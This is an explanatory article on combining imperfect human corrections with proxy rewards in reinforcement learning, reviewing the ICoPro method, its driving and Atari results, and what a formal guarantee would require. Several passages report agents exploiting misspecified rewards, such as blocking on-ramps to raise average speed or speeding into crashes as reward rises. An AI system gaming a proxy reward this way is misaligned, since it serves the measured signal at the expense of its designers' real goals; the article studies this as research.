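# Guarantees for reinforcement learning from human corrections and proxy rewards

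## What do human corrections and proxy rewards each tell a learner?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a simulated car, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, usually from a formula that its designers wrote. For many tasks nobody can write a formula that covers everything the designers want, so the agent trains on a *proxy reward*, which only approximates it. One remedy is to also have a person review some of what the agent did and name an action that would have been better. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, built a method called ICoPro that learns from both signals and allows for errors in each. They tested it by experiment and left for later work the theoretical question of what conditions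 the two kinds of error must meet for the combination to be sure to help.

### States, actions and Q-values

In highway-env, a widely used driving simulator, the agent controls one of many cars on a multi-lane road. A *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment. In the version released with *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), the agent observes the position and speed of its own car and of the four closest cars ahead. Its *actions* are to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or keep its current lane and speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state.

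The simulator's usual reward is a term that grows with speed minus a term for collisions. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page explains that the designers kept it simple on purpose. They did not want to specify every aspect of good driving in the reward, such as a safe following distance, and preferred to see adequate behaviour emerge from learning. In the standard task, described on the Foundation's *Highway* page, the collision penalty is 1 and the speed term covers the range from 20 to 30 metres per second.

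Now suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry while a faster car approaches in the left lane. The agent can cut in ahead of the faster car, or wait one step for it to pass and then move over. The proxy reward gives 1 for each step at full speed and 0 for each step spent behind the lorry or changing lane, and it subtracts a penalty for a crash. Cutting in forces the other driver to brake hard but causes no crash, so the proxy subtracts nothing. The *true reward* (r*) would describe the task perfectly, but the learner never observes it. In this example, it matches the proxy except that it also subtracts 2 for forcing another driver to brake. The *labeller*, the person who reviews the drive, sees the cut-in and marks "wait" as the better action.

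To compare the two choices the agent has to weigh reward now against reward later. The standard device is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which each later reward is multiplied once more for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action there and then following a given policy. With the best possible driving afterwards, the proxy reward gives these values:

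- Full speed in the open lane is worth 10.
- Cutting in earns 0 now and reaches the open lane one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Waiting costs one more step, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

An agent that picks the action with the highest proxy Q-value therefore cuts in. Under the true reward, cutting in is worth only 7 and waiting is still worth 8.1, so the labeller is right.

### The Bellman operator

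No agent can add up an endless future directly. It can start from a guess for every Q-value and improve the guesses in rounds. In each round it replaces every Q-value by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking the best current guess there. This update is the Bellman operator, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

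Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states if the next state is random. The table shows three rounds on the lorry example, using the proxy reward and γ = 0.9, with every guess starting at 0.

| Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on in the open lane | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 10 |
| Move over once the lane is clear | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 9 |
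| Cut in | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| **Largest error** | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 |

Each round multiplies the largest error by 0.9. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the error always shrinks at least this fast, whatever the table. When we apply the operator to two tables of guesses and subtract one result from the other, the immediate reward cancels because it is the same in both. This leaves γ times the average difference between the two tables' best guesses at the next state. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries, and averaging over next states can't increase that difference. So one round reduces the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size. Mathematicians call such an operator a *contraction*.

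The operator leaves only the correct table of Q-values unchanged. Each round multiplies the largest difference between the current guesses and that table by at most γ, so after k rounds the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial one. The error is guaranteed to fall a hundredfold within 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, regardless of the number of states.

The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a learner that knows the rewards and the probability of each next state. It does not directly apply to neural networks, because adjusting a network for one state also changes its output for others.

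### How corrections differ from other feedback

In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, the labeller reviews a short recorded segment of the agent's behaviour, picks one state and names an action that is supposed to be better than the one the agent took. If every action looks fine, the labeller can leave the segment uncorrected. The labeller has their own policy π^L, and the corrective action in state s is π^L(s). Three other kinds of feedback are closely related.

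A *demonstration* is a complete run by the human. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reference for optimal behaviour that does not depend on what the agent did. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but the person has to be able to do the whole task well. Someone who would drive the simulated car badly may still recognise one bad lane change. A good driver's demonstrations may also never include the difficult situations a half-trained agent gets into, whereas corrections start from the agent's own states.

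With a *pairwise preference*, the person watches two segments and picks the better one. People find this easier than giving scores, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but each answer carries little information. If the drive with the cut-in loses the comparison, the learner still has to work out whether the cut-in or something else in the segment was to blame. A corrective action identifies the state where the learner should have acted differently and supplies a replacement action.

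In an *intervention*, the person takes over the controls during the run. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, by Peng, Mo and colleagues, represents this as a switch that is 0 while the agent drives and 1 while the human does. The main advantage is safety during training, which a review afterwards cannot provide. However, the person has to pay constant attention, and once they take over, nobody sees where the agent's own action would have led. A correction after the fact leaves the original run intact.

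Peng and colleagues also treat the absence of an intervention as approval, which is reasonable when a person is watching constantly. It is much less reasonable for corrections, because the labeller sees only a sample of segments and may mark only one state in a segment that contains several mistakes. An unmarked action may therefore be good, a mistake the labeller didn't mark, or an action the labeller never saw.

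### What each signal lacks

The advantage of a proxy reward is that it gives a number for every action in every state, and designers only have to specify it once. But the number may be wrong, and designers are not good at noticing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine reward functions from published driving research and compared the total reward each gave to a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and to one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

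They argue that a full driving reward would have to weigh progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Rules of thumb are a poor substitute. For example, one published design penalized lane changes, which would also discourage moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

The sign of a reward can change which behavior is best. Suppose a driving agent receives −0.1 at every step and −0.5 for a crash, which ends the drive. At γ = 0.9, an endless drive totals −1, so the agent gets a higher total by crashing immediately. The Farama Foundation's documentation rules out negative rewards for this reason. The simulator rescales its rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the −1 for a collision does not make the final reward negative.

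A proxy can also look sound until an agent optimises it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim was a short total commute and the proxy was average speed. Under normal human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Agents trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other cars waiting to join it. The total commute was longer than under human-like driving.

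Other proxies are accurate in what they cover but give the learner very little information. One design that Jiang and colleagues tried gives −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. An agent can learn from this reward, but slowly.

Corrections have different gaps. They are sparse, with labels covering at most 1% of the agent's steps in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and they indicate which action is better but not by how much. In the lorry example, suppose the true reward subtracts an unknown amount p for making another driver brake. Cutting in is worth 9 − p and waiting is worth 8.1, so a labeller who judges correctly marks "wait" whenever p is above 0.9. The learner needs the size of p to weigh this manoeuvre against other risks, but the mark is the same whether p is 1 or 50.

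A correction also doesn't establish that the marked action is the best one available, so a learner that treats every marked action as optimal assumes too much. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue that when a person corrects a robot, we can safely infer only that the corrected behaviour is preferable to what it replaced. They used this weaker assumption to fit models of what people value to 876 corrections from 120 users, and the models were still useful for inferring a person's goal.

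Labellers also make mistakes. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed in timing by over 10 frames, a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The operators were watching recordings, so the pressure of controlling a live robot can't explain the inconsistency. The study tested when to intervene rather than which action to name, but a labeller who picks a state to correct makes a similar judgement.

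Jiang and colleagues expect human corrections and proxy rewards to complement each other because their errors probably occur in different situations. This is plausible but not guaranteed. A designer who rewards speed and a labeller who likes to drive fast could both approve of the cut-in.

### Problem statement, convergence and effectiveness

A theory of learning from these two signals must start with a *problem statement* that specifies what the learner observes, how the labeller chooses corrections, how wrong each signal may be, and what counts as success. The statement must include the true reward, even though the learner never sees it, because without it there is nothing to measure success against.

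*Convergence* means that the learner's estimates settle to a limit. An *effectiveness guarantee* is a proved bound on the *suboptimality gap*, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned policy, both under the true reward. People easily confuse the two because textbook reinforcement learning assumes the reward is correct, and repeated Bellman updates then converge to the correct value function.

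With a proxy reward, a learner can converge without learning the best policy under the true reward. In the lorry example, the table converges as the theorem guarantees, to values of 9 for cutting in and 8.1 for waiting. The resulting policy cuts in, which is worth 7 under the true reward when 8.1 was available, and a thousand more rounds would not reduce that gap of 1.1. The convergence proof works equally well for a good reward and a terrible one, because the reward cancels in its first step. Imitating the labeller doesn't avoid the problem, because a learner that copies someone who always marks "cut in" also converges on cutting in.

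Rachum and colleagues recorded something similar in a full training run. Their reward function subtracted 1 for a collision and added up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Over the first four million steps, the agent learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it began to speed up and crash more often, but its reward kept rising because the extra reward for speed outweighed the collision penalties.

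## How does a method that combines the two signals work, and how well has it done?

ICoPro, short for Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards, runs in cycles of three phases. In the data collection phase, the agent acts and a labeller corrects a small part of what it did. In the finetune phase, the agent learns from the corrections alone, and in the propagation phase it trains on the corrections and the proxy reward together. Jiang and colleagues built the method on Rainbow, a standard form of *deep Q-learning*, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. The network receives a state and outputs one estimated Q-value per action, so the number of actions has to be finite. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

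### Collecting corrections

At the start of each cycle, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps (1,000 in the driving simulator and 5,000 in most of the Atari games that Jiang and colleagues also used). It picks an action at random 1% of the time to keep trying new things. After each step, it adds the state, the action, the proxy reward and the next state to a store of transitions.

The program then draws short segments at random from the new steps, 10 steps long for driving and 25 for Atari. The labeller picks a state in a segment and names a better action, and the program adds that pair to a second store, which it never empties. In the driving experiments, the labeller did this 10 times per cycle for 150 cycles, giving 1,500 labels for 150,000 steps, or 1%. On Atari, the share was between 0.1% and 0.8%.

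The agent never goes back to carry out the corrective action, so the learner has no record of the reward or next state that action would have produced.

### The margin loss

In the finetune phase the network trains only on the labels. A *loss* is a number that measures how far the network is from what its designers want, and training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce it. Jiang and colleagues use a margin loss, averaged over all labelled pairs of a state s and a corrective action a^L:

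L_M = average of { max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a^L, a) ] − Q(s, a^L) }

The term l(a^L, a) is 0 when a is the labelled action and a fixed margin C otherwise. C was 0.05 in the experiments.

In the example of the car behind the lorry, the proxy Q-values are 9 for cutting in and 8.1 for waiting, and the labeller marks "wait". The loss adds 0.05 to the value of cutting in and nothing to the value of waiting, which gives 9.05 and 8.1. It then subtracts the value of waiting from the larger number, so the loss is 9.05 − 8.1 = 0.95. Training reduces the loss by raising the value of waiting and lowering the value of cutting in at the same rate. If nothing else interferes, they stop at 8.575 and 8.525, where waiting leads by 0.05 and the loss is 0.

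The designers choose the margin, and it does not depend on how much better the marked action really is. The loss stays positive until the marked action beats every other action in the state, so it treats that action as the best one available. The phase ends when the network's preferred action matches the label in 98% of the labelled states.

The earliest source that Jiang and colleagues cite for this loss is APID, a 2013 method that adds expert examples to policy iteration. Their more direct model is DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) developed in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* to learn from recorded human play. DQfD uses the margin loss because demonstrations leave most actions untried. The network's estimates for untried actions are arbitrary, and a Bellman update takes the highest estimate in the next state, so an estimate that happens to be high can spread through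 all the values. The margin loss keeps the estimates for untried actions below the estimate for the action the demonstrator took.

In DQfD, the demonstrator performed the preferred action, so its reward and next state are recorded. In ICoPro, the recorded action is the one the labeller rejected, and the preferred action was not tried. The margin loss therefore raises the estimated value of the preferred action, which has no data to support it, above that of the rejected action, which has some.

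### The propagation phase

A few thousand labels leave nearly every state uncorrected. The propagation phase brings in the proxy reward, partly to learn from it and partly to spread the effect of the labels to other states. The first of its reward losses compares each estimate with a one-step Bellman target:

L₁ = average of { Q(s_t, a_t) − [ r̃_t + γ · max over a′ of Q̄(s_{t+1}, a′) ] }²

Here r̃_t is the proxy reward at step t, and Q̄ is the *target network*, an earlier copy of the network that stays frozen for a while so that the targets do not shift with every adjustment.

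Suppose the agent has cut in and the labeller has marked "wait". The record of the cut-in gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting has no target, because the agent didn't wait. In a table, where each value can change separately, the reward loss and the margin loss both reach zero with cutting in at 9 and waiting at 9.05. The agent now makes the right choice, but its value for waiting is wrong, since waiting is worth 8.1 under both rewards.

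The value of 9.05 also affects the step before, when the car is already behind the lorry and also earns nothing. The learner passes back 0.9 × 9.05 = 8.145 to that step. Without the correction it would have passed back 8.1, and the correct figure under the true reward is 7.29. The correction therefore fixes the choice behind the lorry but slightly raises the value of the step before, which should fall. Once the agent starts to wait, its own records give a target of 8.1 for waiting, and the two losses pull in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues do not prove that training on both losses converges.

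The second reward loss looks n steps ahead:

L_n = average of { Q(s_t, a_t) − [ r̃_t + γ r̃_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r̃_{t+n−1} + γⁿ · max over a′ of Q̄(s_{t+n}, a′) ] }²

With n = 20, the setting in most of the experiments, a single update carries a change in value back 20 steps. But the target also depends on what the agent did in between, including its mistakes. If the car waits and then stays behind the lorry for another step although the lane is clear, the two-step target for waiting is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, which is below the 8.1 that waiting is worth with good driving afterwards. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss has no proper theoretical basis when the aim is to learn the best policy, but they keep it because it spreads the labels' effect faster.

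The phase also uses *pseudo-labels*. For a state without a human label, the program takes the action that the target network rates highest and treats it as if the labeller had named it. The same margin loss then applies, and the four parts add up to

L = L₁ + L_n + (1 − w) · L_M(human labels) + w · L_M(pseudo-labels)

with w = 0.5 in the experiments. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for pseudo-labels. They save human effort, and they keep the new policy close to the previous one, which makes training steadier. They expect the pseudo-labels to improve as the network does. But a pseudo-label contains no new information about the true reward. If the earlier copy of the network prefers to cut in, the pseudo-label is "cut in".

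Every training step uses 128 transitions and 128 human-labelled pairs. By the end of a driving run, the method draws these from 100,000 recent transitions and 1,500 labelled pairs, so it uses each labelled pair about 67 times as often as each transition.

### The driving experiments

Most of the experiments used simulated labellers because human labellers would have been too slow for so many runs. Each simulated labeller is a Rainbow agent that Jiang and colleagues had trained beforehand. In each segment, it uses its own Q-values to find the state where its preferred action beats the agent's by the most, and it gives that preferred action as the correction. It labels every segment it is given, whereas a person can leave a segment uncorrected.

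For driving, they wrote five reward functions and used each in turn as the proxy:

| Proxy | Crash | Changing lane | High speed | Low speed | Rescaled to between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRExp | −1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| PR1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | yes |
| PR2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | yes |
| PR3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| PR4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

PR3 and PR4 differ only in the last column, but the rescaling has a large effect. PR3 gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step without a crash, which constantly encourages it to stay on the road, while PR4 gives 0 for the same step, so the agent learns only from crashes.

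The main labeller had trained on PRExp for 330,000 steps, more than twice as long as the learners. It drove at 24 metres per second on average and crashed in 10% of its drives. With its corrections, ICoPro quickly reached about the same speed, distance, crash rate and frequency of lane changes under all five proxies. Rainbow, which learned from the proxy alone, was unstable and often ended up driving worse. Results were similar with a second labeller, which kept to the right, drove more slowly and crashed in only 2% of its drives.

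The two signals do differ in these experiments. For example, PR3 and PR4 do not include speed, so an agent that learned to drive fast under them must have learned that from the labels. But Jiang and colleagues measure success by how closely the agent resembles the labeller, so an agent that copied the labeller's 10% crash rate would count as a success, whatever the true reward is.

They also compared ICoPro with adapted versions of earlier methods. Their version of DQfD drops the finetune phase and the pseudo-labels, and it did about as well as ICoPro at driving. Two others did clearly worse on crashes and distance:

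- **HG-DAgger** learns only by imitation. In the original, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, tested on a real car, a human driver takes over when the car gets into danger, steers it back to safety and then returns control. They designed it this way because they expected people to give better labels when they are fully in control. The adapted version uses corrections after the fact, so its results say little about the original.
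- **PVP**, the method of Peng and colleagues, trains the Q-value of a human action towards +1 and that of the action it replaced towards −1, with no reward at all. They designed it for live takeovers, where the human action really happens and the next state is on record. Jiang and colleagues also tried it with the proxy reward added. They blame its poor results on the fixed values, which do not fit every reward scale. In the lorry example, the reward loss would pull cutting in towards 9 while PVP pulled it towards −1.

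### The Atari experiments

Atari games are harder, with up to 18 actions and much longer episodes. The measure of success was the game's own score. The proxy kept only the sign of each reward, so every gain counted as 1. In Hero, rescuing a miner scores 1,000 points and shooting a creature scores 50, but the proxy gives 1 for both.

The table shows average scores with the larger label budget, which was 2,000 labels for Boxing, 16,000 for Hero and 8,000 for the rest. Behaviour cloning means imitating all the labels at the end of training, without any reward.

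| Game | Proxy alone | Behaviour cloning | HG-DAgger, adapted | DQfD, adapted | ICoPro | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1.99 | 21.39 | 24.95 | 41.71 | 61.52 | 66.05 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 758 | 790 | 1,155 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Battlezone | 17,058 | 16,020 | 16,573 | 18,445 | 20,030 | 24,485 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 3,207 | 4,176 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 13,259 | 17,814 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
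| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,774 | 2,877 | 3,052 | 2,734 | 3,188 | 3,540 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,067 | 2,080 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

The most striking result was in Boxing, where the proxy reward alone achieved very little and imitation reached about a third of the labeller's score, but ICoPro came close to matching that score. In Alien, ICoPro did no better than behaviour cloning, so the proxy reward added nothing. In Ms. Pac-Man, ICoPro beat imitation by 136 points, much less than the variation between runs.

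Jiang and colleagues conclude that ICoPro matched the labeller in every game except Hero. They count a match when ICoPro's average score is within one standard deviation of the labeller's average, which is a loose test when the labeller's scores vary a lot. In Battlezone, for example, ICoPro's average of 20,030 counts as a match for the labeller's 24,485.

With fewer labels, the results were more mixed. In Boxing, ICoPro averaged 61.40 with only 500 labels, although the runs varied widely. In Hero, it averaged 17,863 with 8,000 labels, below the 19,414 that the proxy alone achieved. The labeller played much better than either, so adding good advice does not guarantee an improvement. However, the gap between ICoPro and the proxy is smaller than the variation between ICoPro's runs and might be chance.

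A more basic limitation of the Atari experiments is that the simulated labellers had trained on the same signed game rewards that served as the proxy. They played better than the learner mainly because they had trained for longer. In Boxing, the labeller trained for 10 million steps and the learner for 500,000, so the labeller's score of 66.05 is what the proxy alone can achieve with 20 times the experience. The labeller's corrections helped the learner get there sooner. But because the labeller and the proxy had the same goal, the experiments could not show whether human advice can help an agent whose proxy reward specifies the wrong goal.

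This is still useful when experience is hard to collect. In Pong, ICoPro needed 375 labels and 375,000 steps to reach a full score. An earlier method that also learns from advice on actions needed 10,000 labels and 3 million steps.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what each part contributes, Jiang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. At driving it made little difference whether they left out the finetune phase or the pseudo-labels. On Atari it often mattered a great deal, as these averages for the larger label budget show:

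| Version | Boxing | Hero | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICoPro | 61.52 | 23,344 | 2,360 |
| Without pseudo-labels | 48.19 | 17,805 | 1,835 |
| Without the finetune phase | 51.83 | 8,398 | 2,224 |
| Without either (adapted DQfD) | 41.71 | 17,814 | 2,080 |

In Hero, pseudo-labels raised the score from 17,805 to 23,344 when the network had first learned the corrections in a finetune phase. Without that phase, pseudo-labels cut the score from 17,814 to 8,398, less than half of what the proxy achieved alone. This is probably because pseudo-labels reinforce the choices the network already makes, so they reinforce good choices if it has just learned the corrections and mistakes if it hasn't. That explanation is only a hypothesis, because the other two games do not show the same harm with this budget, and the runs with one part of the method removed used only three random starting points each.

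The human labels must also be used in the propagation phase. When Jiang and colleagues used them only for finetuning, performance fell in driving and in both Atari games they tried.

The method also needed some tuning. By default, each propagation phase makes two passes through the recent transitions and refreshes the target network after each one. This setting made it hard to reach the labeller's score in Seaquest, Battlezone and Frostbite, so Jiang and colleagues used a single pass for those games.

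### Labellers who make mistakes

In the first test of labelling errors, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the labeller's actions with random ones. ICoPro still performed well as long as fewer than 25% of the labels were random. With 50% random labels, it significantly outperformed a labeller that acted at random half the time.

Random mistakes are a mild form of error because they do not all point the same way. Boxing has 18 actions. If half the labels are random, with every action equally likely, the right action still gets about 53% of the labels in similar states, and each wrong one gets less than 3%. A network that averages over similar states can easily tell them apart. Averaging would not remove the bias of a labeller who likes to drive fast and always marks "cut in". The test also added no errors to the choice of which states to correct, although the operators Zhang and colleagues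 studied were inconsistent about that kind of judgement.

In the second, more realistic test, Jiang and colleagues used weaker Atari players as labellers, which made mistakes both in choosing states and in naming actions. The agent often ended up better than its labeller. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the worst labeller scored around −15 and the agent trained on its labels scored above 10. But when the labeller was poor, more labels sometimes made the agent worse, even with a proxy reward to counteract the errors.

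One reason may be that a label in ICoPro keeps the same weight in the loss throughout training. A correct label adds nothing to the loss once the marked action is ahead by the margin. But if the label is wrong, the loss penalizes any better action that ranks first, however long training lasts.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, found evidence of this kind of problem, where imitation that helps at first can hold a policy back later. They trained a robot arm to lay two cables into their slots. Their method learns which actions are close to a human operator's and lets the robot optimise freely among them. After about 70 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts. When they added a permanent penalty for departing from a reference action learned from the human data, it succeeded in 45%. However, they ran each version only once, and their penalty grows with the distance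 from the reference action, whereas a margin loss depends only on the Q-values.

### The study with human labellers

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with fewer than 500 labels from real people in each of three tasks. The labellers read a description of the task and watched an example video, but did not have to play or drive.

For driving, the instructions were to go as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible. The proxy, PR4, only penalizes crashes. The ICoPro agent overtook other cars and averaged 29.0 metres per second, close to the simulator's maximum of 30. Rainbow never learned to drive like this from PR4 alone. Behaviour cloning on the same labels was slightly slower, at 27.9, and crashed in 41% of drives, compared with 22% for ICoPro. So the agent learned from the labels to drive fast and overtake, which PR4 does not reward, and training with PR4 reduced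 the crashes. Nobody specified how the true reward weighs speed against safety, so it is unclear whether crashing in 22% of drives is a good result.

In Pong, the agent scored 7.83 on average, while behaviour cloning scored −11.26. Jiang and colleagues judged the agent's style of play more human-like than the simulated labeller's.

Seaquest is the clearest example of a person pursuing something that the reward leaves out. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and can rescue divers, but the proxy does not reward rescues properly. After 100,000 steps with human labels, the agent rescued 3.2 divers per game. The simulated labeller rescued 1.9 after 4.6 million steps on the proxy reward, and an agent trained by behaviour cloning on the human labels rescued 2.1. The proxy gave some reason to collect one diver, since a submarine that surfaces without one loses a life, but little reason to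 collect more.

These results are closer than the Atari scores to the problem ICoPro is meant to solve, because the human's goals partly differed from the proxy reward, but they are much less extensive. Jiang and colleagues report the spread over 50 test episodes, which does not show how much the results would change with other labellers or another training run.

### What remains unproved

Jiang and colleagues expect the two signals to be wrong in different situations. Their results are consistent with this but do not test it directly, because the experiments compare final performance and do not measure where each signal was wrong.

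The weights in the loss raise the same issue. ICoPro gives imitation and reward equal weight, and Jiang and colleagues note that a designer could change this if one signal seems less reliable. But the designer would need to know in advance which signal that is, and they give no rule for finding out.

That leaves open which assumptions about the two signals' errors would guarantee a benefit. An answer would have to explain why the combination did so well in Boxing, why it did no better than imitation in Alien, and why extra labels from a poor player could do harm.

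## What would a formal statement of the problem have to contain?

Proving that corrections and a proxy reward complement each other requires a definition of the problem that is complete enough to reason from. Jiang and colleagues provide part of that definition. They have symbols for the environment, the proxy reward and the labeller's policy, but they describe the true reward only in words and give no formal measure of success.

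### The parts of the definition

One instance of the problem consists of

(S, A, P, μ, γ, r*, r̃, π^L, σ, m, N)

together with a success criterion.

| Part | Meaning | In Jiang and colleagues' formulation? |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, P, γ | States, actions, probabilities of the next state, discount factor | Yes |
| μ | Distribution of starting states | No |
| r* | True reward | In words only |
| r̃ | Proxy reward | Yes |
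| π^L | The labeller's fixed policy | Yes, with one action per state |
| σ | Rule for which states get a label | Partly: at most one state per segment, but no rule for which |
| m, N | Budgets for labels and for environment steps | No |
| Success criterion | What the learned policy must achieve | Informally: better than either signal alone |

The learner observes the states it visits, the proxy reward after each step, and the labels, but not r*. After N steps and at most m labels, it outputs a policy π̂. Let J(π) be the expected discounted true reward of a policy π from a random starting state, and let π* be the policy with the highest J. The suboptimality gap is J(π*) − J(π̂).

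The labeller's policy should be a probability distribution over actions, because a person who sees the same state twice may name two different actions. The definition should include the labelling rule, because it determines what a missing label means. If the labeller always marks the worst mistake in a segment, an unmarked action is unlikely to be a disaster, but if they pick states at random, a missing mark carries no information. The definition should also include the budgets, because a proxy that achieves little in a short run may be enough in a much longer one, as in Boxing.

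A guarantee also has to cover a class of instances, because a learner that ignored all its data could succeed by luck on a single one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) therefore evaluates a learner by its worst result over a class of environments. Each environment has a true reward and a *corruption function* that turns it into the reward the learner observes. What can be proved depends on which instances the class includes.

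*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a fuller statement of a related problem, in which people compare pairs of runs instead of correcting actions. It writes the true reward as r* = r̃ + g, where r̃ is the proxy and g is an unknown correction, and calls the proxy misspecified if its best policy earns less true reward than π*. The paper proves that a variant of its method loses at most a constant multiple of what an earlier preference-based method loses. The proof also assumes that the true return is a linear function of known features of the run and that a specific formula describes how people choose.

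### Three criteria for success

With a small tolerance ε, the main candidates are:

- **Match the labeller:** J(π̂) ≥ J(π^L) − ε
- **Maximise the true reward:** J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − ε
- **Match the better signal:** J(π̂) ≥ max{ J(π̂_proxy), J(π̂_labels) } − ε

Here π̂_proxy and π̂_labels are the policies a learner would get from the proxy alone and from the labels alone, with the same budgets. A stricter version of the labeller criterion requires the learner to act as the labeller does. Jiang and colleagues' driving results, which compare speed and lane changes, are close to this version.

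To see how the criteria differ, suppose half of all drives start behind the lorry and half start before a clear bridge, and neither situation comes up again. Behind the lorry, the proxy favours cutting in, which loses 1.1 under the true reward, and the labeller correctly marks "wait". At the bridge, the proxy correctly favours keeping up speed, but the labeller is nervous and marks "slow down". That costs two steps at full speed, or 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. With enough data to learn each signal perfectly, the possible policies compare as follows:

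| Behind the lorry | At the bridge | Average loss | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Slow down | 0.95 | Acts like the labeller and matches their value |
| Cut in | Keep speed | 0.55 | Matches the labeller's value and the better signal |
| Wait | Keep speed | 0 | All except acting like the labeller |
| Cut in | Slow down | 1.5 | None |

A learner that copies this labeller perfectly does worse than one that ignores the labels.

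Matching the expert is the usual aim in imitation learning. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, express it as

min over π of max over r in R of [ J_r(π^E) − J_r(π) ]

where π^E is the expert's policy, J_r is the value under a reward r, and R is a set of rewards that contains the true one. A policy that does as well as the expert under every reward in R also does so under r*, so the learner doesn't need to know which reward is true. This has a practical limit. If a human driver responds to hand gestures that the car's sensors can't detect, the car cannot fully imitate the driver, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation will remove the resulting error.

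The designers want to maximise the true reward, but a learner cannot do so if both signals are wrong about the same decision. Matching the better signal is the least that would justify using both, but a learner could meet this criterion by working out which signal is better overall and discarding the other. Jiang and colleagues hope for a policy that beats both signals, like "wait, keep speed" in the table. To guarantee this, a theorem would have to prove a strict improvement over both.

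### Two worlds with the same data

Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee a small loss. Consider one state with two actions, a and b, where the good action earns a true reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0. The proxy reward is 1 for a and 0 for b, but the labeller always marks b as good. The good action could be a, if the proxy is right, or b, if the labeller is right.

The learner receives the same proxy rewards and the same labels in both worlds, so it picks b with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is p if the proxy is right and 1 − p if the labeller is right. These two losses add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2.

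More data doesn't help, because every further label is also b. A better algorithm doesn't help either, because the argument applies to any way of arriving at p. In the worst case, the learner can do no better than toss a coin, so if the same choice comes up at every step and γ is 0.9, it loses at least 5 of a possible 10. A learner that starts out 80% confident in the labeller stays 80% confident, because the data are equally likely in both worlds.

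The argument also rules out a guarantee of matching the better signal. In each world, one of the signals used alone would lose nothing, so a learner that loses 1/2 falls short of that signal by 1/2. The learner can still be sure of meeting only one of the three criteria, matching the labeller. It does so by always choosing b, which loses everything if the proxy is right.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of all rewards consistent with the feedback the *feasible set*, and judges a learner by its performance under the worst-case reward in that set. In the two-action example, the feasible set contains both worlds, so an assumption helps if it removes one of them.

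### The general result

Everitt and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every world has a mirror image in which 1 − r* replaces the true reward r*, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. An agent that collects a true total of G over t steps in the original world collects t − G in the mirror world.

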